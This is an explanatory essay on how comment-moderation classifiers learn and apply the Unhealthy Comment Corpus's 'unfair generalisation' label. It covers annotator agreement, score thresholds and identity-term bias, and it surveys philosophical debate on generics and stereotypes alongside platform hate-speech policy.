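# Unfair Generalisation Labels in Comment Moderation: Group Bias in Classifiers and the Difficulty of Reliable Annotation

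## What the label asks and how moderation classifiers use it

Comment moderation means deciding which reader comments a website publishes, hides or removes. Large sites receive far more comments than their staff can read, so many rely on classifiers, which are programs that score a text for some property, such as rudeness. Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, so the wording of the labelling questions and the way people understand them affect what a website lets its readers say.

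One such label, "unfair generalisation", comes from the Unhealthy Comment Corpus (UCC), a collection of 44,355 short comments from the website of the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues, 2020) introduced the corpus, which was built to capture remarks that fall short of open abuse but tend to antagonise, hurt or put off others in a discussion. Crowdworkers marked each comment for six attributes: hostility, antagonism, dismissiveness, condescension, sarcasm and unfair generalisation.

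People disagree about which comments count as unfair generalisations. A classifier trained on their answers may also learn a cruder distinction than the researchers intended, and give high scores to comments that merely mention a group or express a political opinion.

### The two questions

Suppose a reader comments under a news story about a new bicycle lane, "Cyclists think the rules don't apply to them." An annotator (a person who reads comments and answers questions about them) using the UCC questionnaire would first answer the question "Does this comment make a generalisation about a specific group of people?" and then "If yes, would a member of that group feel that the generalisation is unfair?"

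To answer the follow-up question, an annotator has to guess how someone else would react. An annotator who thinks the remark about cyclists is true should still answer yes if a cyclist would resent it, and Price and colleagues told annotators to try to ignore their own opinion of a comment's substance. But the guess is hard to check, and the wording doesn't specify whether to imagine a typical cyclist or the most easily offended one. Two careful annotators could therefore interpret the comment the same way and still answer differently.

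The order of the questions also matters. Annotators consider fairness only after they have seen a generalisation, so a comment can go without the unfair label for two reasons. "The cyclist in the photo ran a red light" is about one person, so it does not generalise. "Nurses are patient people" does generalise, but few nurses would object to it. The final label does not distinguish these cases. An annotator who takes "cyclists" to mean the riders in the article's photograph answers no to the first question and never considers fairness. That reading is plausible because annotators saw each comment without the article or the comments before it. Annotators who did see a generalisation seem to have called it unfair most of the time. In *Predicting Different Types of Subtle Toxicity in Unhealthy Online Conversations*, Gilda, Giovanini and colleagues (2021) counted 944 UCC comments with the generalisation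 label and 890 with the unfair one.

### Stereotypes, insults, hate speech and toxicity

A generalisation attributes a trait or behaviour, flattering or not, to a group of people as such. The two questions apply to any group, not only ethnic or religious ones. For example, one UCC comment that Gilda and colleagues reprint as an unfair generalisation begins "Progressives ALWAYS go over the top".

A stereotype is narrower than a generalisation because it must be widely shared. *StereoDetect* (2025), a study of automatic stereotype detection, defines one as an overgeneralisation about a social group that most of a society endorses. *A Survey on Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (2025) similarly describes stereotypes as recurrent, socially constructed associations. "Accountants are dull" is a stereotype in much of the English-speaking world. "Accountants are reckless drivers"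 is just as sweeping, but it is only a generalisation because hardly anyone believes it. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding passages in news that trigger cognitive biases, exempts properly hedged statistical claims from its stereotyping category. The UCC questionnaire has no such exemption, so annotators had to decide for themselves whether a sentence like "on average, cyclists brake late" counts as a generalisation.

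An insult can target one person rather than a group, as in "You ride like a fool". The UCC has a separate question for comments intended to insult, antagonise, provoke or troll other users.

Whether a comment is hate speech depends on the grounds of the attack. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* page notes that no universal definition exists, and gives a working one of communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor. "Keep people from that church out of this café" fits this definition, although it attributes no trait to anyone. The complaint about cyclists does attribute a trait, but cycling is not among the protected characteristics in Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram. Meta's rules were once closer to the UCC label. The policy's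 change log shows that the heading "Generalizations that state inferiority" was changed to "Insults". In January 2025, The Intercept (2025) reported, based on the company's internal materials, that generalisations comparing a group to animals or pathogens were still forbidden.

Toxicity, finally, is the property that most comment-scoring tools measure. The term became common through Perspective API, a free scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. Perspective API's *How it Works* page defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. "Oh, shut up, nobody asked you" is toxic and mentions no group. The remark about cyclists is civil enough that many readers would not call it toxic, but the annotators who supplied Perspective's training labels used a looser definition. Rieder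 and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reproduce the instructions, under which a comment could also qualify if it was "otherwise somewhat likely" to drive a user away. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that the public definition requires both rudeness and a likely departure, while either was enough for annotators. A calmly worded generalisation might therefore have been labelled toxic only because annotators expected it to make members of the group leave.

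### From answers to a score

The website that receives the comment about cyclists runs a classifier trained on older comments, rather than asking annotators to judge it. Suppose someone had posted the same sentence years earlier and it had ended up in the UCC.

The corpus's annotators spent an average of 12 to 13 seconds on each comment. In every batch of seven comments, one was a test for which Price and colleagues had already set the answer. They dropped anyone who scored below 78 per cent on the tests and weighted everyone else's answers by their accuracy. At least three people judged each comment, and up to two more did so if the weighted result was too uncertain.

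Suppose five annotators judge the sentence about cyclists, with weights and votes taken from an illustration by Price and colleagues. The weights are 0.78, 0.85, 0.90, 1.00 and 0.95, and only the fourth annotator, the only one with a perfect test record, answers no. The yes answers have a combined weight of 0.78 + 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.95 = 3.48 out of a total of 4.48. The five answers therefore become a single aggregated label, yes, with a confidence of 3.48/4.48, or about 0.78. The corpus also contains the confidence and the individual answers, but a developer who trains on the label alone discards the dissenting answer.

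Agreement across a whole dataset calls for a different measure, because raw percentages flatter the annotators. Suppose that two people read the same 100 comments and each mark ten as unfair generalisations, but that only five of their choices coincide. They agree on 90 comments out of 100: five yeses and 85 noes. That sounds impressive until one notices that two people scattering ten yeses each at random would also agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

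alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement here is 10 per cent. Of the 200 answers in the pool, 20 are yes, so two answers drawn at random differ 18.1 per cent of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.100/0.181, or about 0.45, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Price and colleagues report an alpha of 0.35 for generalisations. They warn that alpha treats every disagreement as a loss of reliability, including disagreement between two reasonable readings of the same comment.

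Developers train a classifier by running thousands of labelled comments through it and adjusting it until its output tends to match the labels. Price and colleagues started from BERT, a language model already trained on general text. According to Rieder and Skop's account of Perspective as it stood in 2021, its engineers converted words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and trained a neural network to connect these with the toxicity labels. In both cases, developers give the program only comments and their labels, with no definition of unfairness or rudeness to apply, so a word that appears often in comments labelled yes tends to raise the score.

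The finished classifier returns a number between 0 and 1. If it gives the newly posted comment about cyclists 0.74, it ranks that comment above one at 0.60, and it is unwise to read much more into the score. Jigsaw describes Perspective's scores as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic, but Hartmann and colleagues reject the interpretation that 74 readers in 100 would object. Jigsaw scaled the scores against an artificial collection in which half the comments were toxic, and they match neither the share of annotators who would agree nor the severity of the comment.

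### From a score to a decision

A score has no effect until somebody picks a threshold, the score above which the site acts. The services described here score toxicity, but a score for unfair generalisation would work the same way.

Coral's *Toxic Comments* guide, written for an earlier version of a commenting system that many newspapers use, gives the default threshold as 0.8. The comment about cyclists scores 0.74, so it appears at once. If the newsroom lowers the threshold to 0.7, the author sees a warning that the comment may be toxic and can rewrite it. A version such as "Some cyclists on my street ignore the lights" might pass. If the author submits the original anyway, the software holds it in the Pending queue, as Coral's *Admin Settings* page calls it, and it appears only if a moderator approves it.

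Other sites attach different consequences to the label. Disqus' *Moderation Settings* offer publishers two profiles: "Balanced" holds a comment labelled toxic for a moderator, while "Strict" deletes it without human review. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports on a trial that Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, ran with 100,000 users in 2023 and 2024. The company hid posts and comments scoring 0.70 or more from the newsfeeds of half the users, and views of offensive posts fell by 95 per cent. Our cyclist-watcher's comment, which scored 0.74, would have stayed on the site but disappeared from those feeds.

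The people who build these tools mostly advise against automatic deletion. Price and colleagues did not design the UCC for training models that moderate without human intervention. They suggested using it first for "nudges", which remind authors how a comment might come across. Jigsaw discourages fully automated moderation with Perspective. Some evidence suggests that prompting authors works. A large randomised trial on Twitter, which Grüning and Katsaros cite, found that asking people to reconsider offensive replies reduced both the sending of those replies and later offensive tweets.

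A site can also use the scores without a fixed cut-off, by having moderators review the highest-scoring comments first. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, using 540,000 hand-labelled tweets. No threshold they tried gave both few false alarms and few misses, but about half of the hateful tweets were among the highest-scoring 3.2 per cent. With this approach, the number of moderators on duty, rather than a threshold, determines how many comments get reviewed.

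### Counting the errors

Five invented comments are enough to show how researchers measure a classifier's mistakes. The scores are invented as well.

| Comment | Aggregated label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyclists think the rules don't apply to them." | Unfair generalisation | 0.74 |
| "As an immigrant, I found the clinic staff very kind." | Acceptable | 0.55 |
| "Pensioners only ever vote for themselves." | Unfair generalisation | 0.35 |
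| "The new lane has halved the parking on my street." | Acceptable | 0.20 |
| "Good article, thanks." | Acceptable | 0.05 |

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well the classifier ranks comments, whatever the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive comment (here, an unfair generalisation) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Two positives and three negatives make six pairs. The comment about cyclists scores higher than all three acceptable comments, and the one about pensioners scores higher than two of them but lower than the immigrant's. The classifier therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of about 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

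Error rates, by contrast, can be calculated only once a threshold is set. At 0.5, the site flags the comments about cyclists and the clinic. The clinic comment is one of the three acceptable ones, so the false positive rate, the share of acceptable comments that the classifier flags, is one third. The classifier misses the comment about pensioners, one of the two unfair generalisations, so the false negative rate, the share of unfair generalisations that it fails to flag, is one half. Raising the threshold to 0.7 leaves the clinic comment unflagged but still misses the pensioner comment. Lowering it to 0.3 catches both generalisations but also flags the clinic comment. No threshold classifies all five comments correctly, because the acceptable clinic comment scores higher than the unfair pensioner comment.

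An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between kinds of comment. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined news comments that crowd raters had judged non-toxic. The language model Claude Haiku flagged 12 per cent of those without the word "you" and 51 per cent of those that used it four or more times. For a single human rater, the figures were 6 and 10 per cent. The model labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

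### Two meanings of "unfair"

When the harmless word is the name of a group, a second meaning of "unfair" becomes relevant. In the UCC, a comment is unfair to a group when it says something about the group that a member would feel is undeserved. Machine learning researchers call a classifier unfair when its errors affect some groups more than others. Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw, whom Rieder and Skop quote, say a model has "unintended bias" when it performs better on comments with some identity terms (words that name a social group) than on comments with others.

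A classifier trained to detect unfair generalisations can be unfair to the groups it is meant to protect, even if every training label is correct. Suppose that the word "immigrant" occurs in 50 training comments and that 40 of these are unfair generalisations. The word alone is then a good predictor of the label, and the classifier will probably use it as one. It might give the comment "As an immigrant, I found the clinic staff very kind" a score of 0.55, but only 0.10 if "an immigrant" is replaced with "a cyclist". At a threshold of 0.5, the site would hold back the immigrant's comment and publish the cyclist's.

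Perspective has shown gaps of this kind. In an older test, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reported a score of 32 per cent for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3 per cent when "a French man" replaced "a Black woman". Both comments would have appeared at Coral's default threshold, so the gap would not have affected the woman there. If both had written something blunter, however, the gap could have put her over the threshold while leaving him just under it.

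## Theory: what makes a generalisation about a group unfair

To answer the UCC's follow-up question, annotators had to interpret the word "unfair" for themselves. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with generalising about people, even in mild sentences. Part of the difficulty is that the grammar of a sentence like "Cyclists run red lights" leaves open how many cyclists do, which makes the claim hard to judge.

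### How generics work

"Cyclists run red lights" is a generic, a sentence about a group with no quantifier (a word such as "all", "most" or "some"). A generic can be true despite exceptions. Leslie (2007), in *Generics and the Structure of the Mind*, points out that "tigers are striped" is compatible with some tigers having no stripes. Nor does a generic mean "most". Saul (2017), in *Are Generics Especially Pernicious?*, discusses two of Leslie's other examples. People accept "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus", although fewer than 1 per cent of mosquitoes carry it, and reject "books are paperbacks", although about 70 per cent of books are.

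Danger seems to make up for low numbers in the mosquito example, and a contrast with another group can do the same. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025) give a political example in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*. People who hear that 25 per cent of Democrats support affirmative action will probably reject "Most Democrats support affirmative action". If they also know that only 5 per cent of Republicans support it, they accept "Democrats support affirmative action". Novoa and colleagues (2023), in *Generically partisan*, conclude that generics lead people to imagine the parties as further apart than they are. According to the University of Michigan's summary of that research, *Generic statements widen the divide between political parties* (2023), readers who saw a generic with new information about one party assumed that the information did not apply to the other.

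Readers may also infer a higher proportion than the writer had in mind. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, describes an experiment by Andrei Cimpian and colleagues about an invented species called "lorches". Some participants were told what percentage of lorches had purple feathers and then judged whether "Lorches have purple feathers" was true. The percentages at which they accepted the sentence averaged about 69. Other participants read the sentence and estimated the percentage, giving an average of about 96. When the sentence said "most lorches" instead, the two averages were almost the same, at 77 and 78.

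The comparison with "most" is flawed, however, because Cimpian's team averaged all the percentages at which people accepted a sentence instead of finding the lowest. "At least one rhino has four legs" is true of a hundred rhinos at every level from 1 to 100 per cent, so averaging would put its threshold at about 50 per cent instead of 1. When Kevin Reuter and two of the review's authors let participants set the minimum on a sliding scale, they found a gap between what people required and what they inferred for "most", "some", "typically" and "usually" as well, so the gap is not peculiar to generics.

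Generics are also hard to dispute. If someone complains that cyclists run red lights, a cyclist might answer "I stop at every light", and the complainer can reply that nobody meant every cyclist. Peters and Ojea Quintana (2024), in *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?*, note that people who use generics can retreat to a weaker reading when challenged. Saul warns of the opposite trick, dismissing a well-founded generalisation by producing a single exception. An annotator has no exchange to go by and must choose a reading alone. The comment is plainly true if it means that some cyclists run red lights, but probably false if it means that nearly all do.

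*What a Loaded Generalization* (Wodak, Leslie and Rhodes, 2015) distinguishes descriptive generics from normative ones, which express how members of a group ought to be. "Boys don't cry" is plainly false as a description of boys, but a parent who says it to a son is laying down a rule. A boy could resent that rule without thinking that anyone had got the facts wrong.

### The dispute over their harm

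Leslie believes that generics do particular damage when they attribute something frightening to a social group. As Saul sets out her argument, one shark attack is enough for many people to accept "sharks attack bathers", because waiting for better statistics could be fatal. Yet when an office chair exploded and killed someone, nobody concluded that office chairs explode. Leslie thinks this is because we see sharks, but not office chairs, as sharing a hidden nature that makes them behave as they do. Psychologists call this way of thinking essentialism. People who essentialise an ethnic or religious group will generalise from one member's crime to the whole group. Leslie adds that hearing generics encourages people to essentialise the group in the first place, which makes them readier to accept further generalisations about it. She therefore recommends using fewer generics and fewer labels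 for racial, ethnic and religious groups.

The main evidence comes from experiments with an invented people called Zarpies. Children looked through a 16-page picture book that showed one Zarpie at a time. Some heard "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", others "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs". Those who heard generics were more likely to essentialise Zarpies, meaning that they thought Zarpie traits were inborn, widely shared and impossible to change. Adults responded similarly, and the effect lasted at least several days. In another experiment that Rhodes and colleagues describe, children heard one speaker say that Zarpies have striped hair and a second speaker disagree. The children essentialised Zarpies more when the second speaker answered "No they don't!" than when the second speaker answered that only *this* Zarpie had striped hair. With "No they don't!", the speakers agreed on no trait,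 but both talked about Zarpies as a kind.

If that is right, even well-meant generics can do harm. Benitez and colleagues (2026), in *Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping*, recorded 192 parents talking about gender with children aged three to five. Parents' generics predicted essentialist beliefs even when they contradicted a stereotype, as "Girls play football" does. This is a correlation, and parents who use generics may differ in other ways. The finding also points to a harm that the UCC would miss, since few girls would call "Girls are great at maths" unfair.

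Saul replies that the experiments made the wrong comparison. "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs" is about many people and "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs" is about one, so it is unsurprising that the generic suggests a shared nature. "Many Zarpies" or "most Zarpies" might suggest it just as strongly. She also thinks that merely mentioning a group can cause the same harm. Someone who remarks that a violent husband belongs to a certain ethnic group implies that his ethnicity is relevant, even though the sentence is about one man. And if people generalise from single frightening incidents, changing the grammar of what they say afterwards will not stop them. Saul would rather ask speakers for their evidence and keep generics such as "Women are expected to want children", which campaigners need to describe injustice.

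Rhodes and colleagues answer that children seldom hear "most" or "many" applied to whole groups, and tend to remember such sentences as generics when they do. This supports the advice to parents better than the claim that generics are special. Direct comparisons have produced conflicting results. In a study that Neufeld and colleagues review, Elena Hoicka and colleagues found that neither generics nor statements with "most" or "many" increased essentialism in children or adults, though both led people to expect the trait in new members of the group. In *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs* (2025), Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues had participants rate invented groups on ten aspects of essentialism. Generics raised the ratings more than quantified or specific statements did.

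The studies may conflict partly because they used different measures. Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil found that generics strongly encouraged adults to see a group as a real kind, whose members have much in common, but had only a small effect on the belief that something inside the members causes these similarities. Neufeld and colleagues also cite evidence against the special role of danger. In that research, a striking trait made people more willing to accept generics about animals and artefacts, but not about humans.

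Several reviewers on both sides are assessing their own experiments. Much of the evidence also concerns children or invented groups, whereas adults who read newspaper comments already have opinions about cyclists and immigrants. Shapira and colleagues found that this matters, since explaining a group's traits by its circumstances reduced essentialism about invented groups but slightly increased it for real ones such as Mexican immigrants. For moderation, the safest inference is that a missing quantifier is a poor test of harm. Changing "Cyclists run red lights" to "Many cyclists run red lights" makes the claim easier to check, but may leave readers with much the same impression.

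### Rival accounts of the wrong

The most obvious complaint about a generalisation is that it is false, or that the speaker has no good evidence for it. Lawrence Blum, in *Stereotypes and Stereotyping* (2004), defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations held in a way that resists counterevidence. A comment shows the generalisation but seldom shows how its author would respond to contrary facts. Erin Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* (2021), rejects the view that stereotypes are false by definition, which she calls the falsity hypothesis, partly because whether a given stereotype is inaccurate is an empirical question.

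It is even harder to establish that a generic is false. Saul describes how Leslie and the philosopher Sally Haslanger both reject a generic that calls a racial group violent, but disagree about whether it is false. Leslie says it is. Haslanger leaves open whether it might be technically true, since oppression can provoke violence, but would still deny it because it suggests that violence is in the group's nature.

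Blum's second complaint applies even to accurate beliefs: a person who sees others through a stereotype overlooks their differences and fails to see them as individuals. Beeghly also examined this idea in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (2018) and concluded that it cannot explain in general what makes stereotyping wrong. A doctor who asks older patients about falls relies on a generalisation, but few patients would feel wronged. The complaint is also easier to apply to conduct than to comments. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a group average has failed to consider that applicant as an individual, but a reader grumbling about cyclists has no particular person in mind.

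The philosopher Jessie Munton locates the mistake in how people apply statistics. In an interview summarised in Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines*, she discusses how accurate beliefs about a group can go wrong when people project them onto new situations. For example, a figure about cyclists at a city's busiest junction is weak evidence about cyclists in a quiet village.

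In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer defends generalising, using the example that bulldogs have bad hips. Perhaps fewer than half of them do, but bad hips are more common in bulldogs than in dogs as a whole, so a buyer would be foolish to ignore the risk. Schauer argues that decisions about individuals also rest on generalisations, though less obvious ones, and that the important distinction is between generalisations with a statistical basis and those without. He does not think a sound statistic justifies every use, and holds that relying on race, in particular, can be wrong even where the correlation is real. Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, similarly argues that bias is not always unfair prejudgement and that it has a constructive role in human life.

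A generalisation's accuracy matters less if the wrong lies in degrading people. Deborah Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), argues that treating groups differently is wrong when it demeans people, which requires both expressing that they have lower moral worth and having the standing to put them down. History and social position therefore matter, so an insult that demeans a persecuted minority can merely annoy bankers. For Hellman, whether a remark demeans its target does not depend on whether the target feels demeaned.

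The UCC relies on that feeling. This makes its test practical, because annotators don't have to investigate how often cyclists run red lights or decide which groups are vulnerable. Peters and Ojea Quintana also note that people often do feel misrepresented by sweeping claims. But people can also resent an accurate claim, or accept a false one that flatters them. A member who calls a remark unfair presumably has a reason, which may be any of those above. For example, one cyclist might object because the figure is wrong, and another because she always stops at red lights.

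### Six sentences, five verdicts

The following facts are invented to make the accounts easier to compare. A sound survey finds that 60 per cent of a town's cyclists ran a red light last month, compared with only 20 per cent of its drivers. Forty per cent of its estate agents overstate the size of the homes they sell, compared with 10 per cent of private sellers. Women do most of the childcare, but nobody has tested whether women or men are better at it. Green Party voters worry about jobs as much as everyone else. Each column gives a possible ground for calling a sentence unfair, and "yes" means the ground applies.

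| Sentence | False or unsupported | Ignores individuals | No statistical basis | Demeaning | Members would object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In the survey, 60 per cent of cyclists had run a red light." | No | No | No | No | Depends |
| "Cyclists run red lights." | Depends | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Women are naturally good with children." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends | Depends |
| "People say the Scots are mean with money." | No | No | No | Depends | Depends |
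| "Green voters don't care about jobs." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Most estate agents exaggerate." | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

These verdicts are debatable, but the columns would differ under any plausible set of verdicts. The two sentences about cyclists rest on the same survey. Both pass Schauer's test, but someone who wants people treated as individuals will object to the bare generic because it does not acknowledge the 40 per cent who stopped. The sentence about estate agents shows that a quantifier can make a generalisation worse. "Most" admits exceptions, but it also commits the speaker to more than half, which is false here. "Estate agents exaggerate" would have been easier to defend, as in the bulldog example.

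The sentence about the Scots is true if people do say it. A commenter might repeat it to mock the idea or to spread it. *GeniL* (Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) captures this difference by labelling generalisations as either mentioned or promoted, but the UCC's questions do not. The compliment to women divides opinion for another reason. Some women would be pleased by it, and others would hear a suggestion that they should stay at home.

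Suppose that two annotators read "Women are naturally good with children". Both understand the questions, see a generalisation and set their own views aside, as Price and colleagues asked. One imagines a mother who takes it as praise, and answers no to the second question. The other imagines an engineer whose colleagues keep asking when she will have a baby, and answers yes. Neither has been careless, and although clearer instructions could specify which woman to imagine, somebody would first have to decide whose objection counts.

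### What platforms prohibit

Platforms avoid some of these difficulties by listing the groups they protect and the claims they forbid. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy covers attacks on people because of their race, ethnicity, caste, nationality, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or serious illness. It covers age only in combination with one of these characteristics, and gives occupation some protection on the same condition, so "Catholic teachers" are better protected than "teachers". Political affiliation is not on the list. The policy protects refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers only from the most severe attacks, which it calls Tier 1.

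Tier 1 includes comparing people to animals or germs, calling them violent criminals or sexual predators, and "harmful stereotypes", which Meta defines more narrowly than the ordinary sense, as dehumanising comparisons that people have historically used to attack, intimidate or exclude particular groups. Meta makes an exception for remarks about less than half of a group. Moderators can apply it to remarks about "some" or "most" of a group, but a bare generic does not specify a proportion, so they have to decide how much of the group it covers, which is the question that makes generics hard to interpret. Tier 2 covers calls for exclusion and insults such as allegations of dishonesty, stupidity or worthlessness.

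Overall, these rules resemble Hellman's account more than the UCC's. They cover degrading claims about listed groups, even if the claims are accurate or no member would object. Evidence does matter in one rule, Meta's ban on "unsupported" comparisons of the inherent intelligence of protected groups.

Before January 2025, Meta's *Hate Speech* policy was broader. It banned generalisations that called a group inferior in appearance, education, intelligence, mental health or moral character. It also banned describing women as household objects, saying that one sex is superior to the other, and expressing dislike for a protected group. In January 2025, Meta removed the last three prohibitions but continued to ban many of the generalisations as insults. Citing political and religious debate, it also began to allow allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation.

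A less conspicuous change affects migrants. The old policy protected them from Tier 1 attacks, which included calling people thieves. The new policy keeps accusations of violent and sexual crime in Tier 1 but moves those of "basic criminality" to Tier 2, which does not mention immigration status. On the wording alone, a user may now call refugees thieves but may not say the same of people of a particular nationality.

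Internal training materials seem to permit more than the public text does. The Intercept quotes them as permitting "ALL behavioral statements (qualified and non-qualified)" about groups, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on allegations of dishonesty. A reader from the country in question might see little difference between "People from that country are dishonest", which describes character, and "People from that country cheat", which describes behaviour.

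Nationality raises a further problem, because the name of a people often stands for its government. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered three such cases under the old rules in *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (2024). One post called Russians and Americans criminals. The Board thought it was more likely about the two states than their citizens, and overturned Meta's removal of it. It upheld the removal of two other comments, which accused all Israelis and all Indians of crimes. The Board recommended an exception for accusations that imply the target is a state, either through the people named, such as soldiers or officials, or through the type of crime, such as an atrocity. The current policy distinguishes people from "concepts or institutions" but contains no exception in those terms.

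None of the six sentences in the table clearly breaks Meta's current rules. Cyclists, estate agents and Green voters are not protected groups. Women are a protected group, but the remark about them is a compliment. The sentence about the Scots comes closest because it links an unflattering trait to national origin, though Meta allows users to quote other people's speech when their intention is clear. The UCC test would probably mark at least three of the six as unfair, including the one about Green voters. A classifier that learned the UCC label perfectly would therefore flag criticism of a party's supporters that Meta's written policy allows.

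## Labelled corpora: how often people agree that a comment generalises

The UCC's annotators agreed only modestly, with an alpha of 0.35 for generalisations. Other researchers who have asked people to identify generalisations or stereotypes report much higher agreement, up to 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These figures are weak evidence that people agree on whether a sentence generalises and disagree only about whether the generalisation is unfair, mainly because the UCC's low score seems to measure agreement on the first question, not the second.

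### The UCC's annotators

Price and colleagues randomly sampled comments of at most 250 characters from an existing archive of *Globe and Mail* comments. They recruited 588 annotators through Figure Eight, a crowdwork platform. The annotators made 244,468 judgements, each covering all eight questions about a comment.

The researchers tested several versions of the questionnaire and found that precise, comprehensive definitions improved neither agreement nor the quality of the answers. They therefore relied mostly on annotators' existing understanding of the words and added short explanations where the trials had shown a need. They explained sarcasm, condescension and dismissiveness this way, but not generalisation. The introduction to the task may have led some annotators to set a higher threshold for generalisation, because it listed "gross generalisations" among the things to look for,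 while the question itself asks about any generalisation.

Price and colleagues added a fourth annotator, and if necessary a fifth, when the leading answer had less than 75 per cent of the trust-weighted vote. The weights ran from about 0.78 to 1, so a single dissenter among three always led to a fourth annotator. Even two annotators with perfect records would have only 2/2.78 of the vote, or 72 per cent, against one with the lowest permitted score. Three annotators with the lowest weight (3 × 0.78 = 2.34) still outvote two with the highest (2.00), so the majority always won among three or five people. The weights affected the label only when four annotators split two to two.

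Most comments seem to have needed the extra opinions. The total averages 5.5 judgements per comment, above the maximum of five, probably because many annotators saw the same hidden test comments. The released data list one comment with 167 judgements. If one judgement in seven went to a test comment, the other comments received about 4.7 each, and at most about one in seven of those stopped at three. Unless the total includes answers that the researchers later discarded, people disagreed about something in most comments, though not necessarily about whether the comment generalised.

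The table gives the main results for each attribute.

| Attribute | Share labelled yes | Alpha | One person's AUC | BERT's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonistic | 4.7% | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Condescending | 5.5% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Dismissive | 3.1% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Generalisation | 2% | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Hostile | 2.5% | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Sarcastic | 4.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
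| Unhealthy overall | 7.5% | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Generalisation is the rarest attribute, but its alpha is typical of this corpus and of the field. Price and colleagues cite values of 0.24 to 0.38 for sarcasm in other datasets, and 0.21 for a hate speech dataset labelled on the same platform.

To compare BERT with a person, they set aside one annotator's answers for each comment and measured how well that annotator and BERT each predicted the combined answers of the others. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. BERT did better than the person on every attribute except sarcasm, but its smallest lead was on generalisation, at only 0.01.

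Even this win makes BERT look better than it is, because BERT can rank comments finely, whereas a person who answers yes or no can only sort them into two groups. The AUC of a yes-or-no answer is the average of the share of positive comments that the person marks and the share of negative comments that the person leaves unmarked. If annotators left nearly all the negative comments unmarked, an AUC of 0.73 means that they marked only about half of the comments that their colleagues had labelled as generalisations. BERT barely improved on that AUC, so the claim by Price and colleagues that it had sufficiently captured the structure of these comments looks generous for generalisation.

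Gilda and colleagues later trained a different neural network on the same corpus. It reached an AUC of 0.81 for hostility but only 0.66 for generalisations, whether or not they were unfair. Hostile comments are easier to detect because they often contain explicit language, whereas a generalisation can consist entirely of ordinary words.

Annotators who thought that a comment generalised did not usually consider it unhealthy. The unhealthy label correlated strongly with hostility and antagonism but very little with the other attributes, and Price and colleagues conclude that their annotators mostly accepted generalising comments as part of a healthy conversation. A newspaper that hid every comment labelled as generalising would therefore hide many that the annotators would have kept.

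Some of the labels are wrong. For example, a comment that called somebody ignorant and added a vulgar insult was labelled as not needlessly hostile. Other labels reflect who the annotators were. To get fluent English speakers, the researchers limited recruitment to ten countries, including the United States, South Africa and Sweden. These annotators judged "Iran and Turkey are the BEST places to be a woman!" to be sarcastic, with 72 per cent confidence, but none of them lived in Iran or Turkey. This is a limitation for a label that depends on how a member of the group would feel. Price and colleagues also warn that drawing every comment from one newspaper could have introduced bias.

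### Which question the 0.35 belongs to

The questionnaire separates generalisation from unfairness, but Price and colleagues report the two as if they were one attribute. They list the share of positive comments under "(Unfair) Generalisation" and the alpha under "Generalisation" alone. The share probably refers to the unfair label. Gilda and colleagues counted 890 comments with that label, or 2.0 per cent of the corpus, and 944 with the plain generalisation label, or 2.1 per cent. The other shares in the list are given to one decimal place, which is precise enough to distinguish the two.

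Judging by its heading, the alpha of 0.35 refers to the first question. Gilda and colleagues read it that way and marked the alpha for the unfair label as not reported. Their reading is not conclusive, because they also marked the alpha for the "healthy" label as missing, although Price and colleagues give 0.26 for the same question under the name "Unhealthy". Still, nothing in the original paper suggests that 0.35 measures agreement about unfairness.

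The corpus has 2,434 condescending comments and 2,066 antagonistic ones, but fewer than a thousand generalisations, fair or unfair. Price and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that it has thousands of positive examples of each attribute.

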